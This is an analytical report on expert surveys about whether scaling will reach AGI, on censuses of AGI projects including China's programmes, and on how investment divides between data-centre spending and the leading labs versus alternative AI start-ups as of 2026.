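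Researchers could doubt scaling without supporting attempts to copy the brain. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62 per cent thought that human-level reasoning would require at least half of a system's techniques to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit logic and rules. This is closer to the neurosymbolic position than to brain-inspired AI. Of those who answered the questions on embodied AI, 80 per cent thought it helpful to learn about embodiment from psychology, neuroscience or philosophy, but that view is easy to agree with and doesn't commit anyone to a design.

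*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey sent to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The 111 people who replied were asked to rate the statement "Existing ML [machine learning] paradigms can produce AGI" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Only 27 per cent agreed, and the average rating was 2.54, slightly below the neutral midpoint.

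His definition of AGI is much more demanding than the usual one, requiring systems that are "better at STEM research than the best human scientists". A respondent could think that existing methods will automate most office work and still disagree with the statement.

Safety researchers were the most confident in existing methods, with an average of 3.57, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry. But their average probably comes from only seven people, because their published averages on all nine of Field's statements are exact sevenths. Field also recruited most of the safety researchers through a single fellowship programme.

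*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), the largest survey to appear in 2026, adds little on the route because it concentrated on risks and benefits, and its 4,260 replies date from June and July 2024. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues criticise earlier surveys for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, which they think hides how uncertain and divided the field is.

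### Why the answers don't form a trend

There is no good reason to believe that support for scaling has risen, although the results, placed in order, appear to show a slow increase. In 2022, 17 per cent accepted a strong claim for scaling. At most 24 per cent of AAAI's respondents thought scaling had a reasonable chance of producing AGI, and 27 per cent of Field's thought existing paradigms could produce it.

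The surveys sampled language specialists, members of a broad scientific society and NeurIPS authors, who work on different problems. All the groups were also small, and people chose whether to reply. Michael and colleagues found that 37 per cent of their respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter and 58 per cent worked in the United States, compared with 35 per cent of the members of the field's main society.

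The questions differed even more, so the same belief could be recorded as support in one survey and opposition in another. A researcher who has believed since 2012 that AGI will come from neural networks plus one new idea would have ticked "artificial neural networks" in Müller and Bostrom's poll and counted as a supporter. In 2022 she would have rejected the claim about scaling, and in AAAI's survey she would probably have answered "unlikely". She might then have agreed with Field's statement if she thought the new idea would fit within the existing paradigm.

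The meaning of "current approaches" also kept changing. In 2022 it did not yet include reasoning models. The first of these came out while AAAI's panel was working on its report, so some respondents may have counted them as a current approach and others may not have. All of these surveys predate the models of 2026. Field warns that survey results from only a few years earlier may no longer hold.

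The surveys are good evidence for the more limited conclusion that the scaling route lacked majority support among academics up to early 2025. In each of the three later samples, most respondents were university researchers, and fewer than three in ten respondents endorsed the claim for scaling or existing methods. These results are poor evidence of what academics think now.

### What the laboratory leaders think

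Demis Hassabis gives roughly even odds that one or two big ideas needed for AGI are still missing. He is unusually well placed to judge, because he has a doctorate in neuroscience, co-wrote a 2017 paper in favour of learning from the brain, and runs Google DeepMind, which scales language models.

His estimate isn't directly comparable with AAAI's 76 per cent, though it sounds far more favourable to scaling, because his is a probability and AAAI's is a share of people. If every AAAI respondent had given scaling a 40 per cent chance of producing AGI, a view close to his, all of them could truthfully have answered "unlikely", and the survey would have reported unanimous doubt. The published answers don't show whether the typical sceptic meant 40 per cent or 1 per cent.

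Hassabis also measures AGI against the best human scientists and artists. Someone with a lower standard could share his view of the technology but give higher odds that no big idea is missing. His estimate will also be hard to check later, because people already disagree about whether reasoning at run time was a big idea or just more scaling.

Other prominent figures range from Daniela Amodei, who suspects that a kind of AGI already exists, to Yann LeCun, who rejects language models as the wrong design. They are too few to treat as a sample, and journalists quote them partly because they hold strong views. Tech Brew (2025), reporting early results from the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, quotes their complaint that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" drown out the range of opinion among researchers.

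### What each group stands to gain

O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone who assesses a technology while having a financial or political stake in it. Nearly everyone whose opinion on AI is worth seeking has such a stake.

Heads of large laboratories need investors to pay for bigger computers, and investors are more likely to do so if they expect scaling to work. Hassabis's even odds fit this incentive only partly, because they leave a large chance that bigger computers won't be enough. But his company also has a large research staff, so it would benefit if success depended on having the best new ideas. Sutskever and LeCun have each left a large company to found a smaller one. Their doubts about scaling are part of their case to investors, though those doubts may also be why they left.

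University researchers have the opposite interest. Few of them can afford to train a frontier model, so if scaling is enough, most of the important work will happen elsewhere. In the survey by Michael and colleagues, 82 per cent of academics thought private firms had too much influence over the field, compared with 58 per cent of people in industry. Specialists in logic have an even more direct stake. AAAI's chapter on reasoning notes that few respondents considered guaranteed correctness essential to reasoning, and suggests publicising the successes of formal methods.

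Many academics also don't aim to build AGI. O'Donovan and colleagues report that only 23 per cent of respondents to AAAI's survey prioritised pursuing it directly, while 77 per cent preferred to design systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits. Someone who has spent a career on medical imaging knows a lot about neural networks but may have thought little about whether they can become generally intelligent.

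Safety research is more urgent if AGI will come soon and from familiar methods, which gives safety researchers a self-interested reason to believe it will. Selection probably influences their views more, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to go into safety research.

Financial incentives don't fully explain researchers' opinions. Field found that people in industry had slightly less confidence in existing methods than academics did, although his industry group was very small. If money alone decided opinions, they should have had more. Researchers' predictions about AGI also tend to go together with their preferences. According to Tech Brew, researchers who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to expect more benefits than risks, but the survey can't show which belief came first.

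### How well have researchers forecast AI before?

Müller and Bostrom begin by warning that predictions about AI are often inaccurate and tend to fall about 25 years ahead, whatever year it is. The median answer in their own poll was 2040, which was 27 or 28 years away at the time.

Müller and Bostrom also recovered two older polls. In 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build computers with adult human-level intelligence. The reported figures are 1 for 10 years, 17 for 20 years, 19 for 50 years and 25 for more than 50 years. Müller and Bostrom label these as percentages, but they add up to only 62, so they may be numbers of people. Either way, nearly three in ten of those who answered expected human-level machines by about 1992. The largest group, at 40 per cent, chose more than 50 years, and their prediction had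 not been proved wrong when the 50 years ended in 2022.

The second poll took place in 2006 at a Dartmouth College conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary. Of 123 people who answered a question about when machines would first be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 50 chose more than 50 years and another 50 chose "never". Nine expected it within 25 years. Six or seven years later, the median respondent to Müller and Bostrom's poll gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2040. Opinion may have shifted, but HLMI, a machine that can do most jobs, is also easier to achieve than a machine that can simulate every aspect of intelligence.

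The Dartmouth participants also answered two questions about the brain. Sixteen of 89 thought that researchers already understood its basic operations well enough to simulate human thought, or would by 2016. Twelve of 110 expected researchers to understand its overall organisation well enough by 2016, while 59 chose more than 50 years or "never". Nobody has yet fully emulated even a worm's brain, so the minority who expected quick progress were too optimistic.

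This record is biased against optimists. A forecast of AGI by 1992 is already wrong, but a forecast of 2080 or "never" can't be proven too pessimistic until AGI arrives.

Narrower forecasts can err in either direction. Some recent ones were too cautious, including Ajeya Cotra's estimate of how fast algorithms would improve and the belief that the ARC-AGI puzzles had exposed a fundamental limit. These mistakes are a reason to discount confident claims that scaled systems will never acquire a particular skill. They don't show that scaling will produce AGI, because systems can succeed on many tests and still lack something important.

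Researchers are not very good at judging one another's opinions either. Respondents to Michael and colleagues' survey overestimated support for scaling by 30 percentage points and underestimated how many of their peers thought that linguistic structure or expert-designed assumptions would be necessary. Those who were "completely confident" in their guesses did worst, with an average error of 20.9 points, compared with 18.5 for those who were only slightly confident. Michael and colleagues point out that such mistakes affect what people work on, since a young researcher may avoid a topic she considers important if she thinks reviewers won't value it. Belief in a consensus on scaling could therefore have drawn people towards scaling even while most of them privately doubted it would be enough.

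## How many organisations pursue AGI, and how has that changed?

The number of organisations pursuing AGI depends on what counts as pursuing it. A count could include every organisation that declares AGI as a goal, only those that can also show work towards it, or every organisation that builds general-purpose AI systems, whatever their stated purpose.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which studies threats to humanity as a whole, found 45 active AGI projects in 30 countries in 2017, and 72 in 37 countries when it repeated the survey in 2020. The 2017 report, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, tried to list every active project, whereas most surveys of the field have described selected ones. One of GCRI's reasons for counting was a theoretical argument that competing projects neglect safety more when there are more of them.

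### What counts as pursuing AGI

In 2020, GCRI included a project if its members were working towards AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence (AI far beyond human level), even if they didn't use the term AGI. It treated brain emulation as a type of AGI. It classed a project as "active" if there had been at least one visible update, such as a paper or a blog post, in the previous three years, so one that had closed in 2019 still counted in 2020.

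GCRI found another 39 projects, mostly small companies, that claimed to focus on AGI or something related but showed little sign of working on it. Including them raises the total from 72 to 111, which slightly overstates the number of declared AGI projects because some of the original 72 never used the term. Declarations are also a poor guide to motives, since only three of the 45 projects that GCRI found at companies said they wanted to make a profit.

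A count of general-purpose systems would be larger still. GCRI left out projects that only did deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, unless they said they were trying to build AGI. It said there were too many to survey individually and that they would have far outnumbered the other projects on the list. This was a sensible way to keep the work manageable, but today's language models came out of deep learning. GCRI didn't count Google Brain, whose researchers helped to invent the transformer, because it judged the group's work to be mostly narrow. A hobby project run by one person could qualify, but GCRI found no AGI projects at the seven large technology companies it searched, which included Amazon, Apple and Alibaba.

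Figures from Beijing suggest how large a count of general-purpose systems might be. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, report that Beijing's Haidian district alone had 1,300 AI companies in 2024, more than 90 of them developing large models. Some of those models were probably specialised, but 90 is more than GCRI's worldwide total for 2020.

### How much of the growth was real?

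Nearly all of the 60 per cent rise in AGI projects, from 45 in 2017 to 72 in 2020, came from a wider search. For the first census, Seth Baum of GCRI searched technical surveys, the AGI society's journal and conference proceedings, and the web. In 2020, he and two colleagues added Crunchbase, a database of companies, GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and suggestions from readers. Using the new methods, they also found that at least 70 projects had been active in 2017.

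| | 2017, first count | 2017, recounted in 2020 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Countries | 30 | 36 | 37 |
| At private companies | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| At companies listed on a stock market | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| At academic institutions | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| At non-profits | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| In government | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| With no institution | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Up to about 15 full-time staff | 25 | 49 | 53 |
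| About 15 to 30 | 14 | 15 | 13 |
| More than about 30 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

(A few projects belonged to two kinds of institution and appear twice.)

Better search methods account for 25 of the 27 additional projects, and growth accounts for the other two. The new methods found 26 of the projects on the 2020 list, so GCRI would have found 46 with the old methods alone, one more than in 2017. Although the net growth was only two, 13 of the 70 earlier projects had closed and 15 new ones had started.

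The counts slightly understate the growth. The 2017 figure includes six projects that had no public website until later, so nobody could have found them at the time. GCRI suggests that about six more projects may have been similarly hidden in 2020. If so, the number of active projects rose from 70 to about 78 in three years, an increase of 11 per cent.

Even the corrected figures are minimums, because GCRI searched mainly in English and used only public information. For example, the Chinese company Horizon Robotics opened a "General AI Lab" in California in 2018, but it isn't among the 72.

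Between 2017 and 2020, private companies gained seven projects while universities lost six. GCRI attributes the academic decline mainly to project leaders leaving. For example, one retired and others moved to companies or to different AI projects. Because the numbers are so small, a few people's career decisions can look like a trend. GCRI suggests that companies' share may have grown because AGI research has begun to bring them short-term profits, or because of general enthusiasm for AI.

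The figure of 37 countries is a broad count, because it includes 14 that had only project partners. Projects had their headquarters in the other 23. The Human Brain Project alone had members in 19 countries. The United States led 32 of the 72 projects, China five and the United Kingdom four.

### The largest projects

Only four AGI projects had roughly 50 or more full-time staff in 2020. Two of them, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, simulated brains, and the other two, DeepMind and OpenAI, trained neural networks.

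This balance depends on GCRI's decision to count brain emulation as AGI, since both simulation projects were mainly neuroscience. If GCRI had counted only projects that said they aimed to build AGI, only two of the four might have qualified.

The Human Brain Project has since ended, while DeepMind and OpenAI have each grown to thousands of employees. GCRI's top size category starts at about 50 staff, so a project that grew from 50 to 5,000 would stay in the same category. The growth of a few laboratories is probably the most important change in AGI research since 2020, and a count of projects would not show it.

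### New organisations, larger ones and new labels

AGI research has grown since 2013 because people founded new organisations, existing ones expanded, and some people began to describe work they were already doing as AGI.

Google bought DeepMind, which openly aimed at general intelligence, in 2014 and gave it access to one of the world's largest stocks of computers. OpenAI was founded as a non-profit in December 2015 with AGI as its goal. In 2021 a group of OpenAI's researchers left to found Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that he dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI", so counting only organisations that say they pursue AGI might leave out one of the leading laboratories.

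More companies began pursuing AGI after the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, started xAI in 2023. A Chinese investor founded DeepSeek the same year, and *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) reports that the company's aim is AGI. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, whose only intended product is safe superintelligence. These companies increased the number of organisations more than the number of people in the field, because several of their founders had already been working on AGI elsewhere.

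Meta and Microsoft both expanded their AGI efforts in 2025, setting up teams with the more ambitious term "superintelligence" in their names. Both companies were already on GCRI's 2020 list, which included a Facebook research project called CommAI and Microsoft's AI research group.

Mergers can lower the count of organisations or leave it unchanged even as AGI research grows. GCRI removed the Canadian company Maluuba from its list after Microsoft bought and dissolved it. In 2023 Google merged Google Brain, which GCRI had not counted, with DeepMind, which it had. This left the count unchanged but put a large group of researchers inside an organisation whose declared goal was AGI.

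Some of the old AGI community has also moved into the companies. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, for example, are at Google DeepMind. Hutter's AIXI project, which was based at a university in Australia, had its own entry in GCRI's census. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, write that within a decade human-level AGI went from "far-fetched speculation" to a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations.

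The evidence that AGI projects have grown larger is stronger than the evidence that there are many more of them. GCRI's corrected figures show slow growth in the number of projects up to 2020, and the new companies since then are prominent but few. A list of famous laboratories isn't enough to update GCRI's total to 2026, because it leaves out small projects that have opened or closed since 2020.

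### China's programmes by route

The most detailed attempts to sort AGI projects by route cover China and come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes about 30 organisations. Ten take the "mainstream" computational route, which relies on large amounts of data and computing power, and ten take a brain-inspired route. The rest work mainly on brain-computer interfaces, which connect a person's brain to a machine and might extend human intelligence instead of creating a separate artificial one.

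GCRI found only five projects led from China in 2020. Two belonged to the internet companies Baidu and Tencent, two to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and one was on GitHub. The count of 30 by Hannas and his colleagues is little evidence of growth over two years, because they read Chinese sources and accepted looser connections to AGI.

Several companies in the computational group had publicly stated AGI as a goal. A vice-president of Tencent called it the company's ultimate aim. Huawei based a five-year investment plan on the expectation of achieving general AI by 2030. In June 2021 Alibaba's research academy announced a trillion-parameter model that it wanted to make the world's leading AGI model. GCRI had looked for an AGI project at Alibaba less than a year earlier and found none. Alibaba may have started a new project since then, or it may have begun to describe the large models it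 was already building as AGI.

The case for including other members of the computational group is weaker. The shopping company JD.com stated a goal of human-like ability in language and speech, which is much narrower than AGI. Bohai University is included because one of its academics promotes AGI and organises meetings on it.

The brain-inspired group consists mostly of public laboratories that map brains, scan them or study how they work. For example, an institute in Shanghai runs a very large database of brain scans, and one in Suzhou makes detailed models of mammalian brains. These laboratories hope AI designers will use their findings, but much of this research would be worth doing even if nobody wanted AGI.

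The boundary between the groups is blurred. The Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences is on the computational list but also has a centre for brain-inspired intelligence. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is on the brain-inspired list, although it built Wudao 2.0, a large model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3.

In 2023 CSET checked these organisations' claims against their research. It collected 850 papers by scientists in China, nearly all from 2018 to 2022, on what it considered precursors to AGI. It first searched for a dozen topics, including memory, common sense and emotion. It then looked for more papers by the same authors and by leading AI scientists, and rejected thousands it considered routine. Seventeen of the 20 computational and brain-inspired organisations had papers in the collection, averaging about 25 each. Two of the other three were brain research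 centres, whose papers CSET left out because AI played only a supporting role in them.

More than 2,000 people wrote the 850 papers, which is good evidence of wide interest in the topics but weaker evidence of interest in AGI. Only 61 of the papers discussed AGI in general, while the rest dealt with subjects such as pattern recognition and planning, which a researcher can study without pursuing AGI. The collection also can't show which route was more popular, because CSET counted a machine-learning paper as brain-inspired if it aimed at a human mental skill, even if it made no use of biology.

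The collection also can't be used to measure a trend. Experts chose its 850 papers by hand as examples of the kind of work they were looking for, so the total depends partly on how long they looked. It can't be compared with the 352 papers in an earlier CSET sample, which was machine-generated and covered a different set of topics.

CSET attributes 70 per cent of the collection to five neighbouring institutions in Beijing. It seems to have added up the papers from each institution, which would count a paper twice if it had authors at two of them. This probably happened often, since the head of the Institute of Automation also runs a school at another of the five, the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The true share is therefore likely to be lower, though Beijing would still be well ahead of any other city.

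### Does China spread its bets more widely?

Hannas and colleagues argue that companies lead AGI research in the United States and Europe and concentrate on language models, while the Chinese state supports several routes at once. They cite many senior Chinese scientists who doubt that language models will be enough. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), says that enlarging existing models cannot produce general AI. Zeng Yi, who is building a system from spiking neural networks, believes that AI has to mirror the structure of the human brain.

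Both men lead institutes devoted to alternatives, so their scepticism is not surprising. Tang Jie's view carries more weight because he founded Zhipu, which develops language models. He expects scaling to keep bringing improvements but doesn't think it guarantees general AI. He suggests that studying how the brain works could help.

Government plans also mention several routes, but give them unequal weight. In May 2023 Beijing's city government published measures to promote general AI. Four of the five items in the technology section were about large models. The fifth called for new paths, including brain-like intelligence and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in real or simulated surroundings. The Chinese state appears to support more routes than Western companies do, but this plan gave priority to language models.

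The main testing ground for the embodied route is Wuhan, an industrial city in central China, where Hannas and colleagues identify two large state-funded groups. One is led by the Institute of Automation, which has worked with Huawei to develop a large model and supply AI to local industry. The partners hope the model will improve through use. The other group brings together Peking University, Tsinghua University and BIGAI. It is building a "large-scale social simulator", a three-dimensional virtual world that uses data about real individuals, groups and public services, and in which millions of simulated people are supposed to interact. Its designers think an AI that acts in such a world will learn in a more human way than a model trained on fixed text. They also want officials to use the simulator to test policies and watch for social problems.

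Hannas and colleagues consider Wuhan a possible alternative route to AGI and think it could matter far more than DeepSeek. That seems premature, because their account relies heavily on statements by the developers and the city, and describes plans and services in much more detail than any sign of general intelligence. A city could supply AI to its factories, build a simulator for its planners and call this an AGI programme without making any progress towards AGI.

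CSET's interest in early warnings may lead it to interpret "AGI" broadly. Its lead author on China, William Hannas, was previously the CIA's senior expert on Chinese open sources, and its studies recommend that the United States monitor Chinese research more closely. This doesn't make its evidence wrong, and CSET is open about its methods.

### Objections to the label and the goal

Some critics say "AGI" is mainly a marketing term. GCRI suggested that some of the 39 projects with little visible work used it to attract attention, for example by appearing in more web searches, and that AGI had become "a valuable brand". The AI Now Institute makes a similar accusation against the largest companies. The criticism is more convincing for organisations that adopted the term after it became fashionable than for DeepMind in its early years, when most AI researchers still avoided the idea of general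 intelligence and the label could hurt a company's reputation as much as help it.

Another objection is that AGI is too confused an idea to guide research, which is why Hannas and colleagues rejected the term in 2022. They pointed out that people usually define AGI by comparison with humans, and then mix in human characteristics such as emotion, consciousness and morality. Developers may then aim for more than they need, or overlook a system that is widely capable but doesn't resemble a person.

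They preferred "general AI", which follows the word order of the usual Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*. "General" there describes the AI, so the term does not imply that the machine must have the "general intelligence" that psychologists measure in people. As they read it, a Chinese laboratory that declares this goal may be aiming for AI below, at or above human level. Counts that combine translated Chinese statements with English ones may therefore mix different goals.

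The distinction has proved hard to maintain. By January 2025, Hannas and colleagues were defining general AI as AI that replicates or exceeds most human cognitive skills, and their paper on Wuhan four months later had "AGI" in its subtitle. These critics of the term adopted it within three years, so its spread among companies is weak evidence that they have all changed what they work on.

A related worry is that the race to AGI has narrowed the field. François Chollet, the creator of ARC-AGI, complained that language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". This is an objection to everyone taking the same route, and a wider range of approaches would address it without anyone giving up the goal of AGI.

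Other critics think nobody should pursue AGI. The computer scientist Bill Joy argued in 2000 that the danger of catastrophe was great enough to justify abandoning the research. GCRI noted in 2020 that outright opposition to AGI was still much rarer than opposition to technologies for enhancing humans, although AGI could change the world just as much. Most writers either supported building it or assumed somebody would build it anyway.

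## Where has the money gone?

Most of the money for AI has gone into data centres and the chips inside them. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft expect their capital spending, which covers buildings and equipment, to reach $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. Companies founded on the view that scaling language models isn't enough have raised about $7 billion since 2024.

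### Capital spending

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the four companies' own figures. Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion. In January their combined plans came to about $640 billion. Between July and September they spent more than $210 billion, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. That quarter's spending also equalled 84 per cent of their 2024 total, which was therefore about $250 billion. Their current plans for 2026 come to nearly three times that total.

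The quarterly figures are unaudited company results, and the totals for the year are forecasts. Both include some spending that has little to do with AI, such as spending on Amazon's warehouses. But most of the third quarter's money went on chips and server sites, according to a Financial Times count cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

SpaceX, which has merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, also plans to invest $88 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027. Bank of America estimates that the largest data-centre companies could together spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027 (LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*).

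### OpenAI and Anthropic

The two leading laboratories mostly rent their computers, so the capital spending above includes many of the machines they use. Their own money comes from investors and customers.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Raised in 2026 | $122 billion by March; $15 billion in November | $65 billion in May; $81.3 billion from selling shares to the public in November |
| Latest valuation | $1.25 trillion | $1.5 trillion at the offer price; about $2 trillion when trading opened |
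| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating loss, July to September 2026 | $10.9 billion, before $2.6 billion of pay in shares | $0.57 billion |

Anthropic's figures are more reliable because it had to publish a prospectus before selling shares. US rules require audited annual accounts in a prospectus, but allow unaudited figures for part of a year. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reports revenues from the filing of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, which should therefore be audited. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports the company's figure of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, which may be unaudited.

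OpenAI is still private, so its results for the quarter come from documents it gave investors, which the Wall Street Journal saw (Jin, *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*). The November fundraising figures come from CNBC's unnamed sources, as cited in Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

Some of the leaked numbers conflict. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* puts OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales multiplied up to a full year) at about $50 billion at the end of September, but cites another report that put it at $70 billion. The lower figure fits the quarter's results much better, because at a pace of $70 billion a year OpenAI would have earned $5.8 billion in September alone, leaving only $4.2 billion for July and August together. According to the article, the two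 laboratories have also calculated revenue differently, so Anthropic's $7 billion lead may be larger or smaller than it looks.

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge. Some of its investors held notes that they could convert into shares, and the charge came from the rise in the notes' value as the company became more valuable. Its operating loss for the half-year was $693 million.

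### Companies that are betting on something else

Several well-known researchers have left large companies to pursue other methods.

| Company | Money raised | Technical bet |
|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs (Yann LeCun) | $1.03 billion, early 2026 | World models that predict events in abstract form and use the predictions to plan |
| World Labs (Fei-Fei Li) | $230 million in September 2024; $1 billion in February 2026 | Models that build and simulate three-dimensional spaces |
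| Odyssey | $310 million, June 2026 | World models that simulate physical surroundings |
| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver) | Over $1 billion, April 2026 | Reinforcement learning without human data |
| Unreasonable Labs (Yuan Cao) | $13.5 million, March 2026 | A language model joined to symbolic reasoning |
| Flapping Airplanes | $180 million, January 2026 | Training methods that need far less data, with the brain as evidence that they are possible |
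| Safe Superintelligence (Ilya Sutskever) | $1 billion in September 2024; about $2 billion in April 2025 | Undisclosed, but aimed at better generalisation |

The AMI Labs figure comes from Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), the World Labs figures from ABC Money's *AMD Closes $8.2bn World Labs Deal, Hires Fei-Fei Li* (2026), and Odyssey's from Dotson's *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation* (2026). Transformer gives the sums for Ineffable and Unreasonable. These are company announcements or press reports, and none are audited.

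Flapping Airplanes is the only company in the table that makes the brain central to its pitch, but it wants to match the brain's efficiency without copying its design. LeCun's design is loosely inspired by the brain, but most of the money in the table is for new engineering. Private investors have put far less into brain-inspired AI than one might expect from the number of papers and manifestos about it.

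The chipmaker AMD bought World Labs for about $8.2 billion in AMD shares, in a deal that closed on 13 November 2026. That sum went to World Labs' shareholders and didn't pay for research, so it doesn't belong in the total.

Together the seven companies have raised about $6.8 billion. The four technology giants' capital spending for 2026 is $730 billion at the midpoint of the range, or $2 billion a day. The alternatives' combined funding is 0.9 per cent of the year's spending, or about three and a half days' worth. The Human Brain Project's €600 million would cover about eight hours. Without Safe Superintelligence, whose method might turn out to be close to scaling, the alternatives' share falls to 0.5 per cent.

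This comparison is a little unfair, because it sets the research budgets of new companies against the cost of buildings and machines that serve millions of customers. The money each side raised from investors in 2026 is a fairer comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic together raised at least $283 billion, and the alternatives raised about $3.5 billion, a ratio of 80 to one.

Both ratios leave out work on alternatives inside the large companies. Google DeepMind has a team working on world models, and its Genie 3 turns a written description into a scene that an AI agent can explore for a few minutes. Microsoft is building models that generate video-game worlds, and Nvidia has a family of world models called Cosmos. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures. The true share of money going to alternatives is therefore higher than 0.9 per cent,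 but nobody outside these companies can say by how much, because none of them publishes what such work costs.

### Does the spending show belief in scaling?

For several reasons, a ratio of 80 to one doesn't imply that investors consider scaling 80 times as likely to lead to AGI as everything else.

Data centres earn money now. In the quarter to September, sales at Microsoft's cloud division, Azure, grew 48 per cent to $33.2 billion, and Google's cloud sales more than doubled (The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth*). A manager can approve a new data centre without having an opinion about AGI, as long as she believes customers will rent it.

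The computers bought for language models can also run other methods. World Labs has run part of its model on AMD's chips, and a large reinforcement-learning system would need many of the same processors as a language model. If LeCun or Silver is right, they would probably rent computers from the companies now buying them. Capital spending is therefore a bet that some kind of AI will need a lot of computation, and it would lose badly only if the successful method needed little computation or different hardware.

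Teams working on new methods also can't use as much money at first. Ineffable has no product, and general-purpose world models are still at an early stage. An early-stage team needs good researchers and enough computers to test their ideas, and another $100 billion would do little to speed it up. Transformer describes AMI Labs as a company with no plans to generate revenue, and a billion dollars is a remarkable amount for such a company.

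Investors can reasonably back a start-up that they think will probably fail. Suppose they pay $1 billion for a fifth of a company that would be worth $500 billion if its method worked and nothing if it didn't. Success would make their share worth $100 billion, so a 1 per cent chance of it is enough to break even on average. Their stake is something like an option, because they can put in more money later if early results are good and lose only the first billion if they aren't.

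Suppliers have a further reason to buy such options, because they can learn how models are changing. Amazon, which plans to spend $220 billion on scaling and its other businesses in 2026, joined the investment arms of Nvidia and AMD in Odyssey's funding round (The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026)). AMD and Nvidia had also both invested in World Labs before AMD bought it. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that designing the next generation of computers requires a deep understanding of how models are changing (Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion*). For a chipmaker, that knowledge could be worth the price even if world models never lead to AGI. World Labs' earlier investors also did well, since AMD bought the company for $8.2 billion and it had been seeking money at a valuation of about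 $5 billion in January.

It is just as hard to infer the probability of AGI from the scaling companies' valuations. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 on a Wednesday evening and they opened at $111.50 the next day, although nobody had learned anything new about the route to AGI overnight. Even the $1.5 trillion valuation doesn't require AGI. If Anthropic eventually kept a quarter of its revenue as profit, and investors valued it at 30 times its yearly profit, it would need revenue of $200 billion a year to justify that valuation, about three times its pace in the third quarter. That target is demanding, but Anthropic might reach it by selling very good office and programming tools.

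Still, some of the money does depend on a more ambitious bet. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus as saying that the company's core plan is to build AI that improves itself, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. The people spending the money apparently expect this too, though investors who bought the shares may not.

### Has investment run ahead of the evidence?

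Companies must pay for computers before they know what the next models will be able to do. No experiment has shown that more scaling will produce AGI, and the best measures of progress come from tasks that are easier to grade than most work. Yet the companies are committing to costs they can recover only if AI becomes much more useful than it is now.

If the equipment lasts five years, the $730 billion for 2026 has to bring in $146 billion a year to pay for itself, before electricity and staff. Adding Bank of America's highest estimate for 2027 raises that to about $380 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together are earning at a rate of $108 billion a year. The comparison is rough, because other customers also use the machines and buildings last longer than chips, but the gap is wide enough to worry about.

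The companies can no longer pay for all this from their existing businesses. In the third quarter of 2025, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon had $36.4 billion left over after capital spending. A year later, they were short by $45.2 billion. Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, together with the software company Oracle, borrowed $218 billion by issuing bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Amazon's advertising business had its slowest growth since the company began reporting it separately in 2022, and AI answers are making Google's search pages less profitable. The results helped cut the four companies' combined market value by almost $900 billion.

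The laboratories have also made long commitments. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts seven contracts for computing capacity worth $630 billion, of which Anthropic can't cancel 70 per cent, or $441 billion. That is about six and a half years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. Mowshowitz puts the total commitments closer to $800 billion. Anthropic's customers have made no comparable commitment. Most pay according to how much they use, and the five largest supply about a quarter of its revenue (Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*), so Anthropic could end up paying for capacity it doesn't need if a few of them cut back.

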